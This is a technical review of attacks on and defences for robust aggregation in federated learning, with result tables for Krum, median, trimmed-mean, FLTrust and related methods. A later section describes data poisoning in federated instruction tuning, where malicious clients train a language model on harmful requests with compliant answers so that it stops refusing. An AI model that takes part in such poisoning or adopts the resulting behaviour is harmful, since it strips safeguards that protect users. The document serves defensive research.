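Such checks need a lot of computing resources. A full table of how the network's parameters vary together would have about 1.4 trillion entries, so DnC works on a random sample of the parameters. A server could also split the model into blocks and check each one separately, but the guarantee would then hold only for each block. With 1,664 blocks of up to 1,000 parameters, the permitted errors can combine to about 41 times the error of one block. Real parameters also vary together, so honest updates differ much more in some directions than in others, and an attacker may be able to hide malicious changes in the directions where they differ most.

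### What the first tests showed

Baruch and colleagues trained on IID data with 51 clients, all of which took part in every round. The attackers knew neither the rule nor the honest clients' data, and estimated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the clients they controlled. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% malicious clients and a shift of $1\sigma$, accuracy fell relative to that baseline by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a version of the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. The drop with Krum is about the same as when every client shifted its update by $1\sigma$, so Krum seems to have selected a malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5% malicious clients, accuracy with Krum fell by a third.

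For 12 malicious clients among 51, the theory limits the shift to $0.36\sigma$ by the corrected formula and $0.60\sigma$ by the preprint's. Baruch and colleagues used larger shifts, $1\sigma$ and $1.5\sigma$, which they took from the example with 24 attackers. Their results show that the rules fail against shifts of this size, but not that the attackers controlled the median in the way the theory describes.

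The backdoor tests are closer to the theory, since the 12 attackers among the 51 clients kept every parameter within $0.2\sigma$ of the average. They wanted the model to assign class 0 to any image with a bright square in one corner.

| Rule | Digits: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | Digits: accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
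| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

On digits, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which an operator would hardly notice. The robust rules did worse than plain averaging here, although with a shift of $1\sigma$ the backdoor worked every time under averaging too.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked whether the message of *A Little Is Enough*, that defences fail outside their own assumptions, was a tautology. The objection has some merit, because the attack works, according to the paper's published abstract, if the variance between the clients' gradients is high enough, and Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that this variance is low compared with the length of the true gradient. But an operator cannot simply choose low variance, and in the paper's tests it was high enough for the attack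 to work during ordinary training on two standard datasets.

The attack also does not contradict the guarantees that make no such assumption. For 12 attackers among 50 clients, the proven $\kappa$ for the median is 8.5, which permits an error of up to $2.9\sigma$ in each parameter. A shift of $0.34\sigma$ is about an eighth of that limit.

### Attacks fitted to one rule

Baruch and colleagues used the same malicious updates against every rule, while Fang and colleagues looked for the updates that would do the most damage to a particular rule. In each round, their attackers try to push the global model as far as possible in the opposite direction to the one it would have taken without the attack. Fang and colleagues prove that any values beyond the most extreme honest one do this against the trimmed mean, as in the "huge value" column of the table above. Against Krum, the attackers look for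 the most harmful update that the server will still select, and send near-copies of it so that it appears to have close neighbours.

They tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The clients' data differed moderately, and the server knew the number of attackers. The table gives the error rate in per cent for two neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for images of tissue samples from cancer patients. The attackers knew the data and models of either their own 20 clients or all 100.

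| Rule | Digits: no attack | Digits: know own clients | Digits: know all clients | Tissue: no attack | Tissue: know own clients | Tissue: know all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 | 29 | 73 | 81 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 | 17 | 69 | 69 |
| Median | 6 | 28 | 32 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Krum fails almost completely on the digits, even when the attackers know almost nothing about the honest clients. Fang and colleagues suggest that Krum does worse because it adopts a single client's update in full. Knowing about the honest clients helps attackers more against the trimmed mean on the digits, because attackers who see only their own clients have to guess which way each parameter would have moved without the attack. With 100 clients, they guessed correctly for 76% of the parameters.

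In the same tests, malicious updates drawn at random from the distribution of honest updates did no harm on the digits. The deviations must point in a consistent direction to do harm.

Keeping the aggregation rule secret helps more with Krum than with the median. In a test with a simpler digit classifier, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, but an attack designed for the trimmed mean left it at 14%. The same two attacks raised the median's error from 13% to 18% and 20%, respectively, though neither was designed for the median.

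An operator can also keep the best version of the model instead of the last one. When the attackers knew only their own clients, this lowered the median's error on digits from 28% to 11%, but Krum's only from 75% to 69%. When they knew all clients, the median's error stayed at 32%. These results also overstate how well an operator would do, because Fang and colleagues picked the best version by its error on the test data.

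Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) presented model poisoning attacks that depend less on the aggregation rule. The Min-Max attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, searches for the most harmful update whose distance from every honest update is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances. A server that rejects updates for being too far from the others could not reject these without also rejecting some honest ones.

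### How much damage remains when attackers know less

All these attackers share information, with each group calculating its malicious updates from the data or models of several clients. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that keeping thousands of hijacked phones in contact would be costly and easy to detect. In its attack, the malicious clients never communicate with each other. Each one knows only its own data and the global models the server has sent it, and uses the changes between those models to judge how far it can deviate.

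The table compares XFED with earlier attacks. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy a CIFAR-10 model lost when 20% of about 50 clients were malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was between 80% and 82% under these three rules. PoisonedFL is the attack from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (CVPR 2025).

| Attack | What the attackers have | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
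|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | the rule and all malicious clients' models | 34.6 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
| Baruch and colleagues | all malicious clients' models | 18.8 | 38.6 | 22.4 |
| Min-Max | all malicious clients' models | 20.5 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Min-Sum | all malicious clients' models | 19.5 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| PoisonedFL | fake clients under central control | 38.2 | 50.9 | 3.5 |
| XFED | one device each, no contact | 26.1 | 51.2 | 21.9 |

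Under each of the three rules in the table, another attack did more damage than XFED. Mouri and colleagues write that XFED outperforms all earlier attacks in almost all cases, which is true for many of the newer defences they tested. More importantly, XFED comes close to the best attack on the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum even though its attackers know much less. The figures are averages over the last tenth of the training rounds, so they would also reflect a late collapse of the model.

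Another simulation of XFED used a dataset of handwritten characters and 50,000 clients, with the server drawing 500 per round. The attack reduced the model's accuracy by 14 points with the median, 16 with Multi-Krum and 21 with the trimmed mean. The attackers still held 20% of all clients, or 10,000 devices. XFED removes the need to coordinate these devices, but someone has to infect them first, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that this is too expensive also applies here.

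### A backdoor that Krum selects

*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, August 2026) shows that Krum gives little protection against a backdoor designed to evade it. The attackers know that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but cannot see the honest updates. They train clean models on their own data to estimate what honest updates look like, then shape the backdoored update so that Krum would give it a low score among the clean models' updates.

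The server drew ten of 100 clients in each of 100 rounds, and three of the ten were malicious every time, which is within Krum's limit. The table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-10 after the last round.

| Rule | Attack | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | simply enlarged backdoor update | 84.0 | 7.9 |
| Krum | constrain-and-scale, an attack from 2018 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| Krum | designed for Krum | 91.8 | 100 |
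| Multi-Krum | simply enlarged backdoor update | 94.4 | 5.4 |
| Multi-Krum | constrain-and-scale | 93.0 | 99.5 |
| Multi-Krum | designed for Krum | 93.1 | 99.7 |

Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds. Picking one of the ten clients at random would have selected a malicious update about 30 times, so Krum's distance check gave no protection beyond chance. Those 29 rounds were enough because the model kept much of the backdoor between them. With only one malicious client per round, the attack still reached 98% under Krum. It also reached 98% under the trimmed mean, which it was not designed to attack.

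Under Multi-Krum, the new attack barely improves on constrain-and-scale. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings in preliminary runs and compared it with only two other attacks, neither of which is among the attacks on robust rules described above. They report that it depends on the attackers' data resembling the honest clients' data, and that it works less well when honest updates are tightly clustered.

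### How the rules and attacks compare

In most papers on attacks and defences, researchers choose which methods to test against, which makes results hard to compare between papers. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, or 2,040 combinations. The table gives accuracy on IID data, averaged over the eight model poisoning attacks and both training methods.

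| Rule | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 73 | 60 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 63 |
| Geometric median | 74 | 67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 89 | 72 |
| Krum | 71 | 70 |
| Multi-Krum | 68 | 70 |
| Bulyan | 68 | 69 |
| DnC | 96 | 76 |

On the digits dataset, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging, and the trimmed mean was barely better. On CIFAR-10, every robust rule beat plain averaging. The median was the best of the classical rules on both datasets, although it needs no estimate of the number of attackers. DnC did better still, with accuracy close to an unattacked model's.

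Surprisingly, random noise did the most damage on average, followed by simply reversing the sign of an update. Baruch and colleagues' attack had practically no effect on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy stayed at about 75%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small shift that the formula prescribes, and say that attackers would have to tune the shift by hand. That fits the 2019 tests, which used much larger shifts than the formula allows.

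Random noise did well in the benchmark, although Fang and colleagues found it harmless. The two results are compatible because Fang and colleagues drew noise from the distribution of honest updates, while the benchmark's noise could be much larger. Noise probably scores so well because the ranking averages over all defences, including several that handle large values badly. An operator runs only one defence, so the worst attack on that defence matters more than the average. The benchmark may not include the worst attack on DnC, since none of its eight attacks was fitted to DnC the way Fang and colleagues fitted theirs to Krum.

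## Why do the rules weaken when honest clients hold different data?

Honest updates differ partly because of noise, which clients can reduce by training on more examples. If clients hold different kinds of data, their updates also differ in ways that more examples cannot remove. The server then has to tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, and a robust rule may well discard the honest client.

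### How a median erases a rare class

Suppose ten honest clients train an image classifier, and only two of them have pictures of a rare class. One parameter matters only for that class. The two clients send 1 for this parameter and the other eight send 0. The mean is 0.2, so with plain averaging the model gradually learns the class. The median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that cuts two values at each end all give 0. If this happens in every round, the model never learns the class, even without an attack.

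Robust rules can also ignore a group that is almost as large as the majority. In an example similar to one in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), six clients send −1 and five send 1. The mean is about −0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1.

An attacker can exploit the differences between honest clients without sending anything unusual. If five honest clients send −1 and five send 1, their mean is 0. One malicious client that copies an update of 1 moves the median to 1. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. All the malicious clients copy the same honest client, so the server cannot filter out their updates without also filtering out a genuine one.

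They tested both problems on handwritten digits. The test without attackers had 20 clients, and each digit was rarer than the one before. The mimic test had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and all digits were equally common. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attackers, IID | No attackers, non-IID | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
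| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

On non-IID data, Krum and both medians did worse than plain averaging in both tests. Centred clipping nearly matched plain averaging, probably because it shortens outlying updates instead of discarding them.

Karimireddy and colleagues report that models with 80% accuracy, trained without attackers, had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test set must have been as uneven as the training data, because such models would reach at most about 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss that a model has not learned most of the digits.

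### Rules that fail with no attacker present

Li and colleagues found worse failures on CIFAR-10. They divided the data among 20 clients so unevenly that every client lacked some classes, and all 20 took part in every round. The clients either sent the gradient of a single batch (FedSGD) or trained for 50 steps before sending an update (FedAvg). The table shows percentage accuracy without attackers. Random guessing would give 10%.

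| Rule | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.4 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 63.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 63.0 |
| Median | 78.8 | 10.0 | 80.7 | 57.6 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 17.1 | 72.9 | 28.0 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 27.1 |

With FedSGD on non-IID data, models trained with the median or Krum learned nothing. With FedAvg, the median came within six points of the mean, but Krum and the geometric median were still more than 35 points behind. FedSGD's single-batch gradients are much less alike than FedAvg's 50-step updates, which may be why the median did so much better with FedAvg. Li and colleagues found that many pairs of these gradients pointed in partly opposite directions.

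Without attackers, the trimmed mean matched plain averaging's accuracy on handwritten digits to two decimal places in all four settings, but the server may not have trimmed anything. When five of the 20 clients were malicious, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 10% on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD under all six attacks. Plain averaging still reached 68% under one of those attacks, which only swapped labels.

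*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison with 100 clients, ten in each round. Without attackers, accuracy averaged over all rounds was 27% for Krum, 39% for Bulyan, 48% for the median, 52% for Multi-Krum, 55% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the geometric median. Most of the attacks, with two malicious clients, changed these figures by a few points, so the choice of rule usually affected accuracy more than the attack did. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so it does not show how much each rule reduced accuracy.

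The geometric median was the best of the robust aggregation rules in one test and among the worst in Li and colleagues' test. Part of the difference may come from how the software approximates the median, because an approximation that stops early, near the mean, has an advantage on non-IID data when nobody attacks.

### A lower breakdown point

The guarantees described earlier assume that a single number, $G^2$, bounds how much honest clients' gradients differ. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that no such bound exists even for some very simple problems. Suppose two clients fit a line $y = wx$ by least squares. One holds the point $(1, 0)$ and has gradient $w$, and the other holds $(0, 1)$ and has gradient 0. The variance of the two gradients is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ does.

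They therefore allow the differences to grow with the honest clients' average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\, \lVert \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data, and $L_H$ is the average of the honest clients' losses. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as that gradient gets larger. In the two-client example, the squared average gradient is also $w^2/4$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ fit exactly.

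Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every problem with given $G > 0$ and $B$ unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

For $B = 0$, this is the familiar limit of one half. Even below the breakdown point, on some problems the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\lambda} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f} \cdot G^2$$

where $\lambda$ is again the lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. The last column of the table gives the middle fraction for ten attackers among 100 clients.

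| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers among 100 clients | Fraction for ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 16 | 0.25 |

The rare-class example shows where the lower limit comes from. The ten honest values have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. With $G = 0$, this gives $B^2 = 0.16/0.2^2 = 4$ and a breakdown point of one sixth, which is reached when two attackers join the ten honest clients.

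To see why two are enough, suppose that eight clients have no data that depend on the parameter, so they always send 0. Two clients pull the parameter towards 1, and another two pull it towards 1,000. One pair is malicious and the other is honest and holds the rare class, but the other eight clients provide no evidence of which is which. The attackers could choose a million instead of 1,000, so the error has no limit. In such examples, the condition $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$ means that there must be fewer attackers than honest clients with the rare class. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses the same construction, with a majority whose loss is nearly flat.

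The formula describes the worst case for a given $G$ and $B$, so a particular federation may tolerate more attackers. An operator also cannot easily find $B$, which Allouah and colleagues estimated with a heuristic in their experiments. For a common class of convex losses, they prove that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\lambda - 1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is an upper limit on how sharply any honest client's loss curves. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\lambda$, this gives $B^2 = 19$ and a breakdown point of 1/21, but the true $B$ may be much smaller.

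A rule may lose its guarantee well before this limit. The convergence proof requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness factor from the earlier guarantees. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the proven values of $\kappa$ meet this condition up to $B \approx 1.1$ for the trimmed mean, but only up to $B \approx 0.44$ for the median. At $B = 1$, the theorem does not cover the median with 10% attackers, although the breakdown point is one third.

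Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single handwritten digit, then added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each after an extra step that mixes similar updates. All four consistently failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B \approx 1.4$, but the experiment is only weak evidence for the formula, because reversing signs is a crude attack and a better one might succeed with fewer malicious clients.

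### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both main repairs average honest updates with one another before applying the robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server shuffles the updates at random, divides them into buckets of $s$ and averages each bucket. It then applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose 20 of 100 honest clients hold the rare class and send 1, while the other 80 send 0. The mean is 0.2 and the median is 0. With $s = 4$ clients per bucket, there are 25 buckets, and usually more than half contain at least one of the 20 clients. The median of the bucket averages is then usually 0.25, so the model can learn the class.

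The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious client can spoil a whole bucket. With 100 clients in buckets of four, 13 attackers in different buckets would control the median of the 25 averages, compared with 50 attackers without bucketing. Rarer classes need larger buckets. If only five of the 100 clients hold a class, each bucket needs about 14 clients. That leaves eight buckets, and four attackers in different buckets could control the median.

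Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing divides the variance between honest updates by $s$ but can multiply the attacker share by as much as $s$. They choose $s$ as large as the rule's tolerance allows. If 6% of the clients in a round are malicious, $s$ is eight for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians and four for Krum. With this choice of $s$, the expected squared error is proportional to the attacker share for the geometric median and Krum. The bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters, but they suspect this comes from how they measure variance. Bucketing adds almost no computation, but choosing $s$ this way requires an estimate of the attacker share.

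*Fixing by Mixing* introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the example with 100 clients, suppose $f = 10$. Only 80 clients sent 0, so the 90 updates closest to a 0 include ten ones, and their average is 0.11. The 90 updates closest to a 1 include all twenty ones, and their average is 0.22. The median is now 0.11, so the rare class regains about half of its proper influence.

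If the operator sets $f = 20$, each client that sent 0 averages 80 zeros, and the median is 0 again. Overestimating $f$ harms every rule, and mixing cannot remove that harm.

For the median, the geometric median and Krum, mixing reduces $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ when attackers are few, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Without mixing, $\kappa$ stays above a fixed value however few attackers there are. The improvement from mixing holds for every set of updates, while the bucketing result holds only on average over the random shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for this. Although the paper promotes a rival method, its objection is sound, because an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers across more than half of the buckets.

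Mixing takes more computation than bucketing because the server has to compare every pair of updates, as in Krum, and the server also has to guess $f$. According to Allouah and colleagues, rules with mixing achieve the best possible order of error but have proven guarantees only up to a breakdown point lower than $1/(2+B^2)$. In their experiment with single digits, the rules failed above one quarter even with mixing.

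### How tests make rules look stronger

Many published tests avoid these difficulties. *Decoding FL Defenses* surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues. About 30% used only MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that the survey describes as intrinsically robust to poisoning. About 40% used simplistic attacks, such as swapping labels. The other four pitfalls it identifies in the papers are homogeneous data, slow-converging training algorithms, a limited range of settings and unfair measures of success.

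Li and colleagues ran the attack from *A Little Is Enough* with a quarter of the clients malicious, using FedSGD, median aggregation and IID data. The model reached 96% accuracy on MNIST but 10% on CIFAR-10, so testing only on MNIST would have suggested that the median stops the attack. Like Baruch and colleagues, they attribute the difference to the smaller variation between honest updates on MNIST.

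Tests on homogeneous data can overstate a rule's robustness. In one attack, each malicious client sends the average of the honest updates, reversed in sign and halved in length. With five attackers among 20 clients, plain averaging still moves the model in the right direction, with a step 62.5% as long as the honest average. On MNIST with FedSGD, the median reached 91% accuracy under this attack with IID data but only 16% with non-IID data, where plain averaging reached 95%.

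The choice of training algorithm can also make a rule look worse than it is. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the median looked useless under FedSGD but nearly as good as averaging under FedAvg, so a paper that tested only FedSGD would have underrated it.

A model can also get worse while its accuracy stays high. Li and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own aggregation rule, which clips updates and then clusters them. On non-IID MNIST with 15% malicious clients, the loss rose to 100,000, the highest value they recorded, but accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right class first, so it did not reflect how badly the attack had distorted the model's probabilities.

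### Tuning language models on many clients' data

Attackers can also blend in with honest clients when the shared model is a language model. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model on their own pairs of instructions and responses. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies malicious clients that train on harmful requests paired with responses that comply. These clients follow the training procedure exactly, so the attack is data poisoning. They aim to produce a model that behaves normally on ordinary requests but no longer refuses harmful ones.

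Ye and colleagues argue that malicious updates look ordinary because honest and malicious clients teach the model nearly the same skill, which is to answer an instruction directly and in detail. Only the subject differs. In one test, ten clients held five different datasets, two of them harmful, with two clients per dataset. The malicious clients did not form a separate group when updates were compared by similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients. Honest clients with different datasets also differed from one another, so the server had no tight honest group to compare against.

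The main experiments tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, for 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server drew three clients per round. The honest clients used real chat conversations, and the attackers used automatically generated harmful data. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that were classified as safe, either by a program that looked for typical refusal phrases or by another language model.

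| Method | Safe by phrase matching | Safe by model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Plain mean | 43.3 | 11.4 |
| Median | 48.3 | 13.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 41.9 | 9.6 |
| Krum | 50.4 | 16.7 |
| DnC | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Plain mean, then safety tuning by the server | 78.1 | 83.1 |

None of the robust rules restored most of the lost safety. The paper's abstract reports that existing defences improved safety by at most four percentage points, but its results include larger gains. With a different set of honest conversations, DnC raised the phrase-matching score from 30.6% to 45.6%, compared with 79.0% without an attack.

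These experiments were also unusually hard for any robust rule. If the server draws three of ten clients each round and three of the ten are malicious, the attackers have a majority in 18% of rounds, and no rule can guarantee anything when that happens. The poor results therefore come partly from the small rounds and partly from the similarity of the updates. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30% malicious, and neither Krum nor DnC raised the model-judged score above 16%.

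Safety tuning worked much better. After the last round, the server tuned the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples generated by another language model, some with safe responses to harmful requests and some with helpful responses to ordinary ones. This tuning caused almost no loss on a general test of helpfulness. The server had to know what kind of behaviour to repair, though it did not need to identify the attackers. It could generate examples of refusals because it expected an attack on refusals, but it would have no such examples for a backdoor whose trigger it did not know.

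## What more can the server use when comparing updates is not enough?

Safety tuning worked in Ye and colleagues' tests because the server added knowledge that the updates did not contain. The one-half limit does not rule this out, because it applies only to a server that sees nothing but the updates. The server can also get more information from a few trusted examples, from clients known to be honest, or from clients' reports on how well the global model works for them. Several recent defences only process the same updates in a new way, so the limit still applies to them, although they may do better below it.

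### A trusted update to compare with

In FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021), the server holds a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it every round as if it were a client. This gives it an update of its own, $u_0$. As Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, describe the method, the server weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of $u_0$:

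$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j c_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i, \qquad c_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\bigr)$$

The trust score $c_i$ is 1 for an update in the same direction as $u_0$, and 0 for one at an angle of 90° or more to it. The server also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$, so attackers gain nothing by sending longer ones.

Suppose the server's own update is 1.05 in the earlier example with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −50. The server gives −50 a score of zero and rescales the other four updates to 1.05, so the result is 1.05. The result would still be 1.05 if four of the five clients sent −50.

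Attackers can do more when the model has more parameters. Every update that gets any weight points at least slightly in the direction of the server's update $u_0$, so the combined update does too, however many attackers there are. But honest updates are noisy. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.3 with $u_0$ and their deviations cancel out when combined. Attackers who can estimate $u_0$, for instance from their own clean data, could all send the same update at 45° to it. That update has a cosine of 0.71, so each attacker gets more than twice an honest client's weight. If 20% of the clients in a round are attackers, the combined update points 30° away from $u_0$, and if 90% are, about 44°. The model still learns from the trusted data, but the attackers also push it in another direction of their choice.

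### How many trusted examples, and how similar?

FLTrust's root dataset had about 100 examples. Rassou and Gonzalez stress that these must represent the clients' data. If the root data lack a rare class, $u_0$ barely reflects that class, and an honest client with mostly such examples may get a score near zero. The server then ignores the client for the same reason the median would.

Their own method, FoggyTrust, is meant to solve this with intermediate servers called fog nodes. Each fog node serves a group of clients with similar data and runs FLTrust with its own root dataset. The central server then averages the groups' updates or combines them with another method. They tested it with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. Half of each client's images came from one favoured class, and clients with the same favoured class shared a fog node. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fang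 and colleagues designed the two middle attacks in 2019.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Swapped labels | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6 | 51.7 |
| Enlarged backdoor update | 50.4 | 52.1 |

FLTrust lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy under two attacks designed against other aggregation rules. Rassou and Gonzalez blame the mismatch between the root data and the clients' data, but they also could not reproduce the original paper's high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

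The comparison gives FoggyTrust an advantage, because its ten fog nodes had 100 root examples each, or 1,000 in total, while FLTrust had only 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten nodes, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack was 78.8%, compared with 95.2% for FLTrust. The extra data may therefore matter as much as the hierarchy. The simulation also sorted the clients by their favoured class, but a real server would have to infer that class from something like location.

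A test on wildlife photographs used three real regions as groups. Under the attack designed against the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0% and FoggyTrust's from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging did better than both, with and without an attack, so this test gives no reason to use either defence. The test lasted only 200 rounds.

The server can also use trusted data to set a cut-off instead of a weight. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called Balance, which accepts an update only if it is close enough to the server's own. The permitted distance, relative to the length of the server's update, shrinks as training goes on. Honest clients with unusual data do not become more alike at the same rate, so the rule may exclude more of them late in training.

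### Selecting models by their loss

A server with trusted data can also test the models that clients send. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server calculates each model's loss on its trusted examples. It then splits the losses into a low group and a high group by 2-means clustering, with the lowest and highest losses as the initial centers, and averages the models in the low group. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious.

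They claim that the method needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. Their argument is short. Let $f$ be the true loss, and suppose that the loss on the trusted examples differs from it by at most $\delta$ for every model. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss, that model's trusted loss is no higher than any honest client's, whatever the attackers send. The new global model therefore satisfies

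$$f(w_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} f(w^i) + 2\delta$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients. More trusted examples make $\delta$ smaller, but only if they come from the same distribution as the clients' data. Otherwise part of $\delta$ remains, however many examples the server has.

This inequality covers a server that keeps one model, but the method they tested averages a group of models, and attackers can influence which models that group includes. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.5 and four malicious ones have a loss of 2.0, not much better than guessing among ten classes. If a fifth attacker sends a model with a loss of 100, that model forms the high-loss group alone, and the server averages the other nine, including the four malicious ones. Yue and colleagues warn that colluding attackers can send such decoys to protect one another. Kritharakis and colleagues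 assume that malicious clients act independently, so their tests include no decoys.

In those tests, five of ten clients were malicious and the data were IID. On CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy stayed at about 65% under attacks that swapped labels, reversed signs or added noise, compared with 67% without an attack. The median reached 33% or less. Multi-Krum matched the new method on CIFAR-10 even though its proof does not cover five attackers in ten, which suggests that the attacks were mild. On handwritten digits with swapped labels, however, Multi-Krum fell to 50% while the new method stayed at 98%. These results support the new method when half the clients are malicious, but Kritharakis and colleagues did not test it with only one honest client.

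The server also had far more trusted data than in FLTrust. The experimenters set aside as many test examples as one client held and gave the server the rest of the test set. This left it with 5,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for the digits, about as many as each client trained on. An operator with that much clean data may gain little from the clients.

The experiments do not cover non-IID data, which is left to future work. If an honest client has unusual data, its model may have a high loss on the trusted examples, and the server would then discard it every round. A backdoored model can still pass the test if no trusted image contains the trigger.

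### Consistency from round to round

FLDetector (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses the record of earlier rounds to detect malicious clients. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one and from how the global model has changed since, using an estimate of the loss function's curvature. It flags clients whose updates differ from the predictions over several rounds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues report that FLDetector detected malicious clients accurately under several attacks, and that existing robust aggregation rules then produced accurate models from the remaining clients' updates.

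For example, suppose a client's loss is lowest at $w = 3$ and its gradient is $w - 3$. At $w = 0$ the client sends −3. If the global model then moves to 0.5, the server predicts −2.5, and an honest client sends roughly that. An attacker who invents a new value each round will miss the prediction. But comparing updates with a client's history detects only inconsistency, so it fails against an attacker who pretends that its loss is lowest at −3 and sends 3 and then 3.5.

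The server also needs several updates from the same client, which it rarely gets from phones. A client with a good record can still attack later. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that alternate between honest and poisoned updates to gain trust.

### Does copying an update make new rules unnecessary?

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang et al.) argues that researchers can strengthen existing rules instead of inventing new ones, because newer rules either need clean data or still fail against sophisticated attacks. In its method, FoundationFL, the server chooses one client's update, adds copies of it to the clients' updates as "synthetic" updates, and then applies the median or the trimmed mean.

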